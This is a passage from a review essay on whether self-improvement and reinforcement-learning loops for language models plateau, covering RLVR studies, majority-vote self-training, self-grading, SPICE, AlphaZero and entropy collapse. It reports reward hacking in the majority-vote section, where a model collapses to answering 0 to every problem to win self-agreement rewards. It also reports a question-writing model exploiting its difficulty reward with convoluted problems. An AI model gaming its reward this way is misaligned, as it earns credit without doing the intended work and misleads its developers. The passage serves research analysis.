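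In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with RLVR and examined it using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into separate features that people can often interpret. RLVR mostly strengthened features that respond to arithmetic symbols, paragraph breaks and the markings around formulas. Features for the content of a problem, such as names and units, grew weaker.

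Much of the improvement in the score also came from formatting. An answer earned a reward only if it was correct and appeared inside a particular wrapper. By that standard, accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the researchers ignored the wrapper, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, which is within the margin of error. They reproduced the effect without training by strengthening the same features in the base model, which raised its strict score to 19.2%.

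They then took Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model built for maths, and collected 29 school word problems that it got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards. With 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%. The result fits Yue and colleagues' findings well, but these problems were already within the base model's reach, so we can't conclude much about hard ones.

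The same study also supports the method reading. The 1.5B-Instruct model's scores had levelled off, which Du and colleagues traced to a training schedule that gradually reduced the size of each update. They resumed training from the point where progress had stopped and ran 2,000 more steps with updates of constant size. Accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they describe as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Similar scores in the paper have margins of error about 16 points wide from end to end, so chance could account for part of the gain. They ran the 64-attempt test on the other model, so we don't know whether the longer training let this one solve any problem that the base model couldn't.

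### Longer training and outside help

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, argue that both sides are right about different stages of training. At first RLVR exploits the good answers the model already finds, and the range of problems the model can solve may shrink. Later RLVR begins to explore, and the range may grow.

Their toy model has three actions, which we can think of as three ways to start a solution. One is common and earns a moderate reward, another is common and earns nothing, and the last earns the most but rarely comes up. A training step changes an action's score, from which the model computes the action's probability, by an average of

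η π(v) [(1 − π(v)) A(v) − Σ π(u) A(u)]

Here π(v) is the action's current probability, A(v) is its advantage, the sum runs over the other actions, and η sets the step size. Because π(v) multiplies everything else, a rare action's probability hardly changes. Early in training, the moderate action does better than the worthless one, so its probability rises until it dominates. The best action will still occasionally appear in a group with the moderate one. If the moderate action earns 0.5 and the best earns 1, the average reward of such a pair is 0.75, so training then lowers the moderate action's probability and raises the best one's.

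The argument depends on the two good actions having different rewards. In ordinary RLVR every correct answer earns 1, so training does not push the model away from a method that always works. If only the rare action works, the model faces the exploration barrier again. The theory therefore fits best where a common approach succeeds some of the time and a rare one succeeds more often.

Yao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems and gave it 256 attempts at each test problem. On AIME 2025, the base model and the GRPO-trained model each solved 14 of 30 problems, while a model trained with a GRPO variant that only makes below-average attempts less likely solved 20. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 20 problems, and all four trained versions solved 22. Sharpening alone doesn't predict gains with this many attempts, but these gains amount to a few problems for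 one model. The variety of the outputs fell and then rose again with three of the four algorithms, as the theory predicts, but with standard GRPO it collapsed and didn't recover.

The best-known case for longer training is ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), by Liu and colleagues (2025). According to Yao and colleagues, the ProRL team argues that earlier studies stopped after a few hundred steps, before new abilities had time to develop. ProRL keeps training stable for longer by periodically resetting the optimiser's running record of past updates and the reference model that limits how far the trained model can drift. The team concludes that longer training reaches new solutions. Yao and colleagues repeat that conclusion without giving pass@k scores at large k, so their account is weaker support than the experiments that include such scores.

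The ProRL criticism applies to Yue and colleagues' own run, which ended at 450 steps. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, a run that stopped 450 steps after switching to the stricter reward would have looked like a failure. But Yue and colleagues' pass@256 fell at every measurement, so a longer run would have had to reverse the trend.

Cai and colleagues combined RLVR with a small amount of training on a teacher model's solutions. They worked with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they gave the current model 256 attempts at every training problem, then picked ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it didn't solve at all. They trained the model on the teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems, then ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

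On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a set of 500 competition problems, curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the base models left 538 problems unsolved, and the curriculum-trained models solved 226 of them. The curriculum-trained models also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved, so the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350.

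The average change for RLVR alone is small, but individual results moved a lot in both directions. Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, above the 33.3% it reached with the curriculum. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 73.6% to 55.4% on the 500 competition problems. Plain RLVR therefore sometimes expands the range of problems a model can solve, and Yue and colleagues' result does not hold for every model, even among models of similar size.

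The teacher's solutions come from outside the model, so the study can't show that a model passes its own limits unaided. It does show that a little help may be enough. Each model saw about 60 worked solutions across the three rounds, and with further RLVR these led to gains on problems the teacher had not worked on.

### What "beyond the base model" means

A language model gives every word a probability above zero, so every possible text has some chance of appearing, including a proof that no mathematician has found yet. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that even random words would eventually include a correct solution if k, the number of samples, were astronomically large. Taken literally, the claim that RLVR adds no answers the base model couldn't already give is therefore trivially true, because the base model could give any answer.

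The claim is meaningful only for a fixed number of attempts. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 256 attempts will produce a correct solution about 2.5% of the time, and a study with that budget will usually count the problem as beyond the model. A developer who can run 100,000 attempts will get about ten correct solutions to train on. Estimates of what a base model can solve also differ between studies. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts and counted 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 as solvable by Qwen2.5-7B. Cai and colleagues gave it 256 attempts and measured 40%, or 12 problems.

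The amount of training also matters. Yue and colleagues' longest run made eight attempts at 128 problems in each of 450 steps, spread over 2,000 training problems. That is about 230 attempts per problem, slightly fewer than the 256 they used to measure what the base model could solve. A solution too rare to appear in the test was therefore usually too rare to appear in training, and the model could learn it only through what it picked up from other problems. The run is good evidence about RLVR at that scale, but much weaker evidence about RLVR with a thousand times as many attempts.

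Learning from other problems can make a model more reliable at each step of a solution, which can let it solve problems it almost never solved before. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, so 64 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 50%, the model solves the whole problem about once in 32 attempts, and at least one of 64 attempts succeeds 87% of the time. The base model could already do every step some of the time, but in practice only the trained model can solve the problem. This may be how the easier puzzles helped in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment.

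Whether plateaus limit recursive self-improvement depends heavily on which of these cases is typical. If the model can already solve most unsolved problems, but only rarely, the limit depends on the compute and time needed to find solutions. It then moves whenever attempts take less compute, checks get faster, or practice on parts of a problem carries over to the whole. In that case even pure sharpening is valuable, because raising a solution's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 cuts the expected number of attempts needed to find it by a factor of 5,000.

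Some solutions are too improbable to find by sampling. One that requires 20 unfamiliar choices in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, comes up on average once in 10^60 attempts. Training can reach it only if something rewards the choices separately, or if they also turn up in problems the model can already solve. To establish premise (2), supporters of the limit reading would have to show that important solutions are this improbable and that training can't reach them by either of these routes. Pass@k curves for whole problems don't measure either of these things.

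## Where the loop gets its judgement of right and wrong

In the RLVR experiments, the models learned from their own attempts, but people supplied the answer key or tests used to grade them. In other loops, the model also grades its own attempts. "Learning from one's own outputs" describes both kinds of loop, but premise (2) may hold for only one of them.

### Sorting loops by their evaluator

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators from formal checkers, such as programs that verify mathematical proofs, down to a model's assessment of its own work. They observe that evidence of self-improvement gets stronger towards the top of the ranking. This may partly be because improvement is easier to measure on tasks with a formal checker, which also gives researchers a reliable score.

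For the plateau argument, the important difference is which of the model's mistakes an evaluator can correct.

| Loop | What decides that an output is good | What it leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating its own text | Nothing | Every mistake |
| Majority vote | The model's most frequent answer | Any mistake more common than the right answer |
| Marking its own work | The same model's verdict | Mistakes the model does not recognise |
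| Questions from documents | An answer the model takes from a passage | Badly posed questions, errors in the passage |
| Running code | The program's output | Programs that misdescribe the world |
| Proving theorems | A proof checker | Statements that are valid but pointless |
| Chess self-play | The rules of chess | Nothing about who won |

Proof checking and running code are mixed cases, because the model produces nearly everything except the verdict. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, imagines a program that starts with a list of unproved theorems and a proof checker. It earns a point for each new valid proof and can add lemmas, smaller results that help prove larger ones. It might eventually prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem. The checker would reject any proof with an invalid step, but it doesn't measure which lemmas are worth proving.

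In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write small simulated worlds as Python programs. Each program sets out how some variables depend on others, such as how a drug affects a protein and the protein affects a tumour. Running the program gives the exact answer to questions such as what would have happened without the drug. A model improved at causal reasoning by training on worlds it had written itself, but the researchers tested only one round.

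The answers are correct for the simulated world, which may not match the real one. When the researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter model to turn a clinical scale for stroke severity into a program, it succeeded in 52 of 100 trials when it worked step by step and in 20 of 100 when it worked in one go. A loop that trained on the failed programs would learn answers computed exactly from a wrong version of the scale.

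*CoEvo* (2026) uses a fixed set of coded domain rules to settle disagreements between a model's answers. It calls such loops "oracle-grounded rather than unsupervised", where an oracle is any source of reliable verdicts. The model never sees a worked solution, but the loop still depends on knowledge that people put into the rules.

### AlphaZero: self-made games and outside rules

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is the best evidence that a model can learn a great deal from its own outputs. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of a game but no human games to study. Its network started with random settings, so its first games were close to random play.

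For each position, the network estimates a probability p for every move and a value v, which predicts the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). The program then searches through possible continuations, guided by these estimates, and chooses moves according to how often the search visited them. At the end of the game, the rules give the actual result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training adjusts the network to reduce

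(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large. Here π is the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and the sum runs over the moves. The first term corrects the predicted result, and the second makes the network more likely to choose the moves that the search preferred.

Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.6, and the player goes on to lose. The first term is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56, and training lowers the estimate for that position and others like it. Both players use the same network, so they may both wrongly rate a certain attack as winning. The attacking player will still lose, and training on that result will correct the estimate. If the network judged the final position itself, it could make the first term zero by matching its earlier estimate.

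Silver and colleagues trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of three games, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate the games and 64 to learn from them. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training. It won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It beat Elmo, the leading program for shogi (Japanese chess), by 90 wins to 8 with 2 draws, and it won 60 of 100 games of Go against an earlier DeepMind program that had trained for three days.

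AlphaZero went from random play to surpassing the best existing programs by training only on games it generated itself, with no outside signal except the rules.

Few domains outside games have rules that can correct a model as it trains itself. The rules of chess determine the result of every possible game, however strong the players become. An answer key covers only problems somebody has already solved, and no rule determines which of two essays is better or whether a research project was worth doing. Self-play also gives a model an opponent of exactly the right strength, whereas a model that writes its own exercises has to know or find out the right answers.

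AlphaZero's skill was also narrow. Its training method worked for chess, shogi and Go, but *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. An AI that could speed up AI research would need much broader abilities, and its developers would need evaluators for most of them.

### When agreement earns the reward

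When there is no rule or answer key to check answers against, the simplest substitute is a vote among the model's own answers. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each maths problem 32 times. Answers that matched the most frequent one earned a reward of 1, and the rest earned 0. They used three training sets of 919 to 17,398 problems and tested the model on competition problems it had not trained on.

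The vote worked surprisingly well at first. The model's single-attempt accuracy roughly doubled with all three training sets. With two of them, its best scores matched those from training on the true answers. With DAPO, the largest and hardest set, it reached about 75% of the final score from training on the true answers.

A vote can help when the model's most common answer is correct. If half of its answers to a problem are correct and the rest are scattered among many wrong answers, the correct answer wins the vote, and training raises its share from 50% towards 100%. If a wrong answer is the most common, like 398 in the arithmetic example, training reinforces that one instead. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward pushes the most likely answer's probability to 1, whether or not it is correct.

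If each problem were independent of the others, single-attempt accuracy would rise to the accuracy of the starting model's majority vote and then plateau. In practice, learning from one problem can change the majority answer on another. Yang and colleagues describe a version of this method that trains on the test questions, without their answers, and ends up more accurate than that original vote.

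On DAPO, however, accuracy on the test problems collapsed after about 400 to 600 training steps instead of plateauing, while agreement among the model's answers jumped. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every problem. This is reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing what its designers wanted. A vote compares only answers to the same question, so a model that always answers 0 agrees with itself perfectly and gets the full reward.

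*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also found the right expression for a question about a spinning wheel, then answered 0.

The evidence is less clear on how much ability the model loses in such a collapse. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that scores on tests of coding and general knowledge stayed about the same after a collapse under majority voting, but fell after a collapse under rewards for the model's own certainty. Shafayat and colleagues, however, saw their collapsed model write almost random text before its fixed answer.

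Shafayat and colleagues ran three further experiments that help to explain the collapse:

- They collected the majority answers once, from the base model, and trained on those instead of holding new votes. Training was stable and the scores were comparable, so most of the benefit seems to have come from what the base model's votes already contained.
- They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model did not start hacking the reward even after three passes through the data, and it scored about as well as a model trained on the true answers to the full set. Choosing the easy problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed, which needs no answer key, also worked.
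- They trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer to nearly every problem, and its accuracy levelled off without falling. The researchers suspect that with so few problems, it is easy to reach agreement on each one separately, and the reward then has nothing more to teach.

So the same reward can produce a plateau or a collapse, depending on the training problems. The researchers could also avoid the collapse by stopping training in time, but they chose when to stop by testing the model on a small set of problems with known answers, which is an outside signal. Similarly, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, concludes that newer safeguards for majority voting reduce the model's tendency to confirm its own mistakes, but that the reward still depends on the answers the model already tends to give.

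### A model that marks its own work

A model can also read its solutions and judge whether they are correct. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested how close this comes to training with true answers. They gave the loop only a base model and a set of problems, so it was strictly closed except for the problems.

Most of the experiments used logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. If Bob were a knight, Ann would be one too, and her statement that he is a knave would be true, which is a contradiction. So Bob is a knave and Ann is a knight. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

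The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each one several times. A solution counted as good if, for example, at least 60% of the verdicts were "correct", and as bad if at least 60% were "incorrect". The researchers discarded the rest and used DPO to make the good solutions more probable than the bad ones. In a comparison run, they used the true answers instead of the model's verdicts. The table shows the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on puzzles with two to eight people.

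| Training | Model's own verdicts | True answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Puzzles with 2–3 people | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Puzzles with 2–3 people, then 4–5 | 44.8% | 53.3% |

Qi and colleagues report a persistent gap of 8 to 13 points, which they get by comparing various self-marking methods with the best result in the table, 53.3%. Comparing like with like gives a gap of 5.9 points after one stage of training and 8.5 after two.

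Repeating the loop on the easy puzzles brought smaller and smaller gains. Accuracy rose from 40.7% to 43.3% in the second round and 44.1% in the third. These figures may overstate the progress, because they are the best results from several verdict thresholds the researchers tried in each round. In the third round, the other thresholds gave 40.4% to 42.6%.

Replacing the model's verdicts with true answers for the third round alone raised accuracy to 52.6%. The network could therefore still learn a great deal from easy puzzles when its own verdicts had almost stopped helping. This is strong evidence that the evaluator caused the plateau in this experiment, because the model and the type of puzzle stayed the same.

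A larger model did better when it judged its own solutions. Gemma 3 12B started at 47.5% and reached 52.8% after it revised its wrong solutions in response to its own feedback and trained on the pairs of wrong and corrected solutions. One round with true answers brought it to 53.6%. Qi and colleagues note that the model reached 98.5% of the score with true answers, but it made about 87% of the improvement (5.3 of 6.1 points). Their smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, gained nothing from revision, although true answers raised its score from 7.8% to 12.5%.

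If this pattern continued, larger models might grade their own work well enough to close the gap. That would weaken the case that plateaus limit recursive self-improvement, even in closed loops. But the 12B comparison used only one round with true answers, and the 4B model gained much more from a second stage. Qi and colleagues leave open whether the trend continues. They also found that self-training barely changed pass@32, which suggests sharpening.

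Gains were smaller on general maths and science problems, many of which have no answer that a program can check. After training on 20,000 of these, the 4B model improved by 1.6 points on a set of competition problems and 2.9 on word problems with tables. The researchers think the model often couldn't tell a sound argument from a plausible but flawed one. But they can't rule out that the training problems were too different from the tests.

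### SPICE: questions from hidden documents

Documents may provide an outside signal for subjects where no program can check the answer. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) had one model play two roles. As the Challenger, it read a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and wrote a question, taking the correct answer from the passage. As the Reasoner, it answered without seeing the passage. The questions were multiple choice or had short answers, such as a number or formula, that a program could compare with the Challenger's answer.

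The Reasoner earned 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The Challenger's reward depended on how many of the Reasoner's eight attempts were correct:

reward = exp(−(V − 0.25)² / 0.02)

V is the variance of the results, which is s(1 − s), where s is the share of correct attempts. If four of eight attempts are correct, V is 0.25 and the Challenger earns the full reward of 1. The reward is 0.82 if six are correct, 0.37 if seven are, and 0.04 if all or none are. The penalty for an invalid question is 0.1. The Challenger does best by asking questions that the Reasoner gets right half the time, so the questions should become harder as the Reasoner improves.

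The Challenger's questions did get harder. Early in training, it read a passage about solar eclipses and asked for the diameter of the Moon, which the passage stated. Later, from the same passage, it invented a planet whose moon exactly covers its star during an eclipse and asked how far away the star was. The step-200 Reasoner's success rate fell from 55% to 35% on questions from later versions of the Challenger, while later versions of the Reasoner raised the success rate on the step-200 Challenger's questions from 55% to 85%.

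Liu and colleagues compared SPICE with R-Zero, in which the model writes questions without documents, and with Absolute Zero, in which the model writes programming problems and checks the answers by running code. They also compared it with a fourth method, in which a fixed model with 32 billion parameters writes the questions. The table shows average scores on eleven tests of maths and general reasoning.

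| Base model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Larger question writer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE had the highest average for all four models, 5.7 to 11.9 points above the base model. But in 19 of the 44 individual test results, SPICE's score equals the best score among the other rows to the decimal place. Five of these ties are on AIME, where each score is an average over 32 runs. This many exact ties are unlikely to be chance and may indicate a reporting error, so the size of SPICE's lead needs independent confirmation.

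The most useful comparison for premise (2) is an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes. The base Qwen3-4B model scored 35.8%. It reached 43.9% after training with documents and 40.7% after training without them, so about 60% of the gain remained without the documents. The choice of documents also mattered. Training on maths documents alone gave 53.4% on the maths tests and 29.8% on general reasoning, while training on general documents alone gave 44.4% and 37.0%.

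Documents are also a weaker evaluator than the rules of chess. The eclipse passage gives the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which the Challenger used as the answer to its question about the invented planet. That answer is right only because the model set up the geometry correctly, and the passage could not have corrected a mistake in the geometry. In *SPARK*, Park, Kim and Choi (2026) also object that plain text rarely states how facts in different places relate. They replace the text with a graph of linked facts, but another model identifies many of the links, so that model's mistakes become part of the evaluator.

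### Whether ungrounded loops always stall

Liu and colleagues claim that without an outside source, models "inevitably plateau or collapse". They argue that false statements in a model's questions and answers build up as it trains on them, and that a question writer with the same knowledge as the solver cannot set it a real challenge.

The evidence in SPICE doesn't establish that self-play without documents "inevitably" plateaus. The paper supports this claim by citing R-Zero, whose longer run did peak and decline, and *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, whose abstract reports the opposite, that models can improve without additional data. In SPICE's own ablation, the model trained without documents improved less, but a lower score after 640 training steps is not a plateau. The model trained with documents also ran for only 640 steps, so the experiment can't show that it would avoid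 a plateau.

The studies by Shafayat and colleagues and by Qi and colleagues provide better support, because they followed the loops until progress stopped or reversed. Together they justify the narrower claim that loops relying on the model's own judgements have usually stalled or collapsed with the models and methods tested so far. The 12B model's gains and the stable training on easy problems are reasons to expect exceptions.

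### Schaul's conditions for learning in a closed system

Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a closed system could in principle keep improving. He describes an agent inside a system that receives nothing from outside, and an observer who measures the agent's performance but cannot send the results back in. The agent can then master any ability the observer cares about if the system meets three conditions:

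1. **Feedback.** The system must contain a substitute for the observer's judgement that gives the agent enough information and stays in line with what the observer wants.
2. **Coverage.** The agent must keep producing experience across everything the observer cares about, without narrowing to a few familiar patterns.
3. **Scale.** The system needs enough computing power and memory.

Schaul treats scale as a temporary obstacle, but feedback and coverage as fundamental ones. Good feedback doesn't guarantee coverage, as the exploration barrier in RLVR shows, and coverage cannot make up for bad feedback. Reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct an agent's behaviour, but nothing inside the system corrects the feedback itself. Uncorrected errors in the feedback can lead to failures like the majority-vote collapse.

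When the agent's inputs and outputs are both language, he calls the process "Socratic learning". He argues that if feedback and coverage hold, only the available resources limit it. But in 2024 he judged that no existing way of training language models provided good enough feedback. Predicting the next word rewards imitation of existing text. Human preferences match what people want but have to come from outside the system. A model trained to predict those preferences can work inside it, but the agent can learn to exploit the model's errors.

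Schaul uses "closed" more broadly than the strict sense of a closed loop would allow. His imaginary mathematician counts as a closed system even though it contains a proof checker, because the checker was there from the start. AlphaZero would count too. So he could be right that closed systems can improve without a fixed limit even if a model that relies only on its own verdicts cannot. He also concedes that the proof checker avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

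For everything a proof checker can't settle, Schaul proposes "language games", which are exchanges in language with written rules and a score at the end. A reliable score is easier to design for one narrow game than for all of language. The agent would play many games, and a "meta-critic" would decide which to keep. This makes evaluation easier because the meta-critic can wait to see what a game teaches and needs to keep only the games that help on balance. But it still needs a measure of what helps. One measure he suggests is a set of test tasks that stands in for the observer's interests, and somebody would have to choose those tasks and update them as the agent outgrew them.

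### Improving the evaluator

Chen and colleagues expect improvement against a fixed outside evaluator to level off eventually. They distinguish it from open-ended improvement, in which the system also changes its own standard of what counts as better. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the first kind. A fixed maths test stops being useful once the model can solve all of it, whereas the rules of chess never need improving. Yang and colleagues add that people cannot write new tests as fast as an automated loop can use them up.

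Evidence on whether an evaluator can improve along with its model is limited. Qi and colleagues found that their 4B model judged solutions more accurately after one round of training on its own verdicts, but its scores still levelled off in later rounds. In the majority-vote experiment, updating the votes as the model changed did no better than keeping the base model's votes and made training less stable.

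An improved evaluator also needs checking. If the model checks it, the loop is as circular as before. If people or experiments check it, the loop has an outside signal again, and the speed of improvement depends partly on how fast that signal arrives. In AI research, experiments can settle whether a new training method works, but not which problems are worth studying. Chen and colleagues place judgement about the choice of problems at the top of their ranking of evaluators, and identify it as the main reason people are still in the loop.

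## Repairs to stalled loops and how far they went

If plateaus come from faults in current methods, researchers should be able to find the fault behind a particular plateau, fix it and see the loop improve further. Several teams have tried this since 2025, and their repaired loops did improve. How strongly this supports that explanation depends on whether the loops stalled again and whether the repairs worked by bringing in outside knowledge.

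### How entropy collapse stalls a loop

Researchers have closely studied one fault, entropy collapse. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. It is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) when the model gives two tokens an even chance, and 0 when it is certain. Policy entropy is this value averaged over all the tokens in the model's answers to its training problems.

Suppose a model solves geometry problems with algebra on 80% of attempts and with a diagram on 20%. Algebra works more often on the easy problems, and diagrams work more often on the hard ones. If most of the training problems are easy, the loop stalls in four steps:

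1. Algebra earns more reward overall, so training makes it more probable.
2. The share of attempts that use a diagram falls, say from 20% to 0.5%. The chance that a group of eight attempts includes at least one diagram then falls from 83% to 4%.
3. The model almost never tries a diagram on a hard problem, so it can't find out that diagrams work better there.
4. The eight attempts are now so alike that they usually all succeed or all fail, and GRPO learns nothing from such a group.

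*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which training lowers entropy. Rewarding a token that is already likely concentrates the probabilities further. For example, if a choice between two tokens moves from 80/20 to 90/10, its entropy falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Rewarding the rarer token spreads the probabilities out, and a move from 80/20 to 70/30 raises entropy to 0.61. Overall, entropy falls when the covariance between a token's log-probability and its advantage is positive, meaning that likely tokens tend to do better than average. In the paper's runs, this covariance stayed positive almost throughout, so entropy kept falling.

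*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes a search agent that stopped exploring. The agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps.

### A formula for the ceiling

Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and programming problems. On average, 76% of the improvement and 73% of the fall in entropy came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps. By step 800, the models had made more than 93% of their gains. The score R and the entropy H followed a simple curve:

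R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. The term exp(H) is the model's perplexity on its own text, so the score rises linearly as perplexity falls. The rise ends when perplexity reaches 1, because the model then has no uncertainty left to remove.

Suppose a is 30 and b is 80, with scores in percent. At an entropy of 0.5, perplexity is 1.65 and the score is 30.5%. At an entropy of 0.1, the score is 46.8%. At zero entropy, it reaches its ceiling of b − a, or 50%. Researchers could estimate a and b early in a run and predict where the score would level off.

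The formula for calculating a ceiling in advance is weaker evidence for the limit reading than it appears, because it only covers runs in which nobody tries to control entropy. It also doesn't show that low entropy causes the plateau. A model that learns the right answers becomes more certain of them, so its entropy would fall even if low entropy did no harm. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* notes that researchers still debate whether entropy collapse is an inevitable by-product of better performance. One way to test whether low entropy causes the plateau is to keep entropy high and see whether the final score improves.

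### What happened when researchers kept entropy up

A simple entropy bonus didn't work, so Cui and colleagues limited how much the model learns from the tokens that lower entropy most. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of tokens with positive covariance out of each update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance.

According to *Recipe*, a page in the documentation for the reinforcement learning library verl, KL-Cov raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average score from 45.8% to 52.2% and its AIME 2024 score from 21.8% to 36.8%. The 7-billion-parameter model gained only 2 points on average. So the training method was partly responsible for the plateau, at least in the larger model.

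Other teams change different parts of the update. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces entropy collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages and adjusts their weight. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy* tightens one of the limits on how far a single update can move a token's probability. ProRL's periodic resets have a similar purpose.

*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) compares methods over up to 400,000 training samples. Ordinary GRPO levelled off after about 100,000. Clip-Cov tripled the useful length of the run, but its score dropped after 300,000 samples because entropy rose out of control and made training unstable. The paper's own method, Entrocraft, makes entropy fall along a straight line and had the best long-run score. Nobody knows yet when or why Entrocraft would stop improving.

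Entropy also falls in healthy training, so a system that reacts to every drop may do damage. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents on long tasks, treats a sustained fall as a collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. When both happen, the system returns to an earlier version of the model and encourages it to explore. This let training continue past the point where the original run would have stalled.

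### Self-Guided Self-Play

When a model fails every attempt at a problem, more varied attempts don't help much. The model needs easier problems to practise on first, and people supplied them in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiment. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to get a model to write useful practice problems itself.

In earlier loops such as R-Zero, the model that writes the questions is rewarded mainly for making them the right difficulty. Bailey and colleagues argue that such loops plateau because, over a long run, this model learns to exploit the reward by writing complicated problems that teach the solver nothing useful.

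The Stanford team worked on proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. They gave three roles to copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that its developers had already trained heavily on Lean:

- **The Solver** tries to prove theorems.
- **The Conjecturer** reads a theorem that the Solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one for practice.
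- **The Guide** scores how useful the practice theorem is and how cleanly it is written.

The team chose 3,323 target theorems, mostly translations of school, competition and undergraduate maths problems into Lean. In every round, the Solver made eight attempts at each target and each practice theorem. It then trained on its correct proofs, but only for theorems it had proved in at most half of its attempts. The Conjecturer trained on the product of two scores:

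reward = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is zero if the Solver never proved the theorem, or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise it is the share of the Solver's attempts that failed. The Guide scores each theorem on its relevance to the target (0 to 5), the complexity of its conclusion (0 to 4) and whether any of its assumptions are redundant (0 or 1). R_guide equals relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy), or zero if complexity is 3 or 4. The table shows two practice theorems of equal difficulty.

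| | Clean theorem | Theorem with three unrelated "or" clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| R_solve | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Relevance | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | 1 | 3 |
| Redundant assumptions | 0 | 0 |
| R_guide | 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 | 0 |
| Reward | 5.25 | 0 |

Because the scores multiply, the Conjecturer can't make up for a convoluted theorem by making it harder.

Bailey and colleagues ran the loop for about 200 rounds, much longer than in earlier studies of this kind. They measured the share of target theorems that the Solver had proved at least once, and fitted the same curve that Khatri and colleagues used for RLVR. The fitted asymptote was 67.1%, which they report as 7% higher than that of the best of three reinforcement learning baselines. The loop passed that baseline's asymptote in fewer than 80 rounds.

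After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter model had also proved more of the targets than DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model almost a hundred times larger, did with four attempts at each. The comparison favours the small model, which trained on the targets and made about 1,900 attempts per target, counting those on practice theorems. The result shows that a small model can gradually solve problems on a fixed list, but not that it is better than the larger one at proving theorems.

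The gains on the hardest targets are better evidence of progress past a plateau. The baseline left 1,346 targets unproved after 4 million attempts. Self-Guided Self-Play proved about 130 of them, almost 10%, after 8 million attempts, so the extra attempts may explain some of the difference.

### How much the Guide contributed

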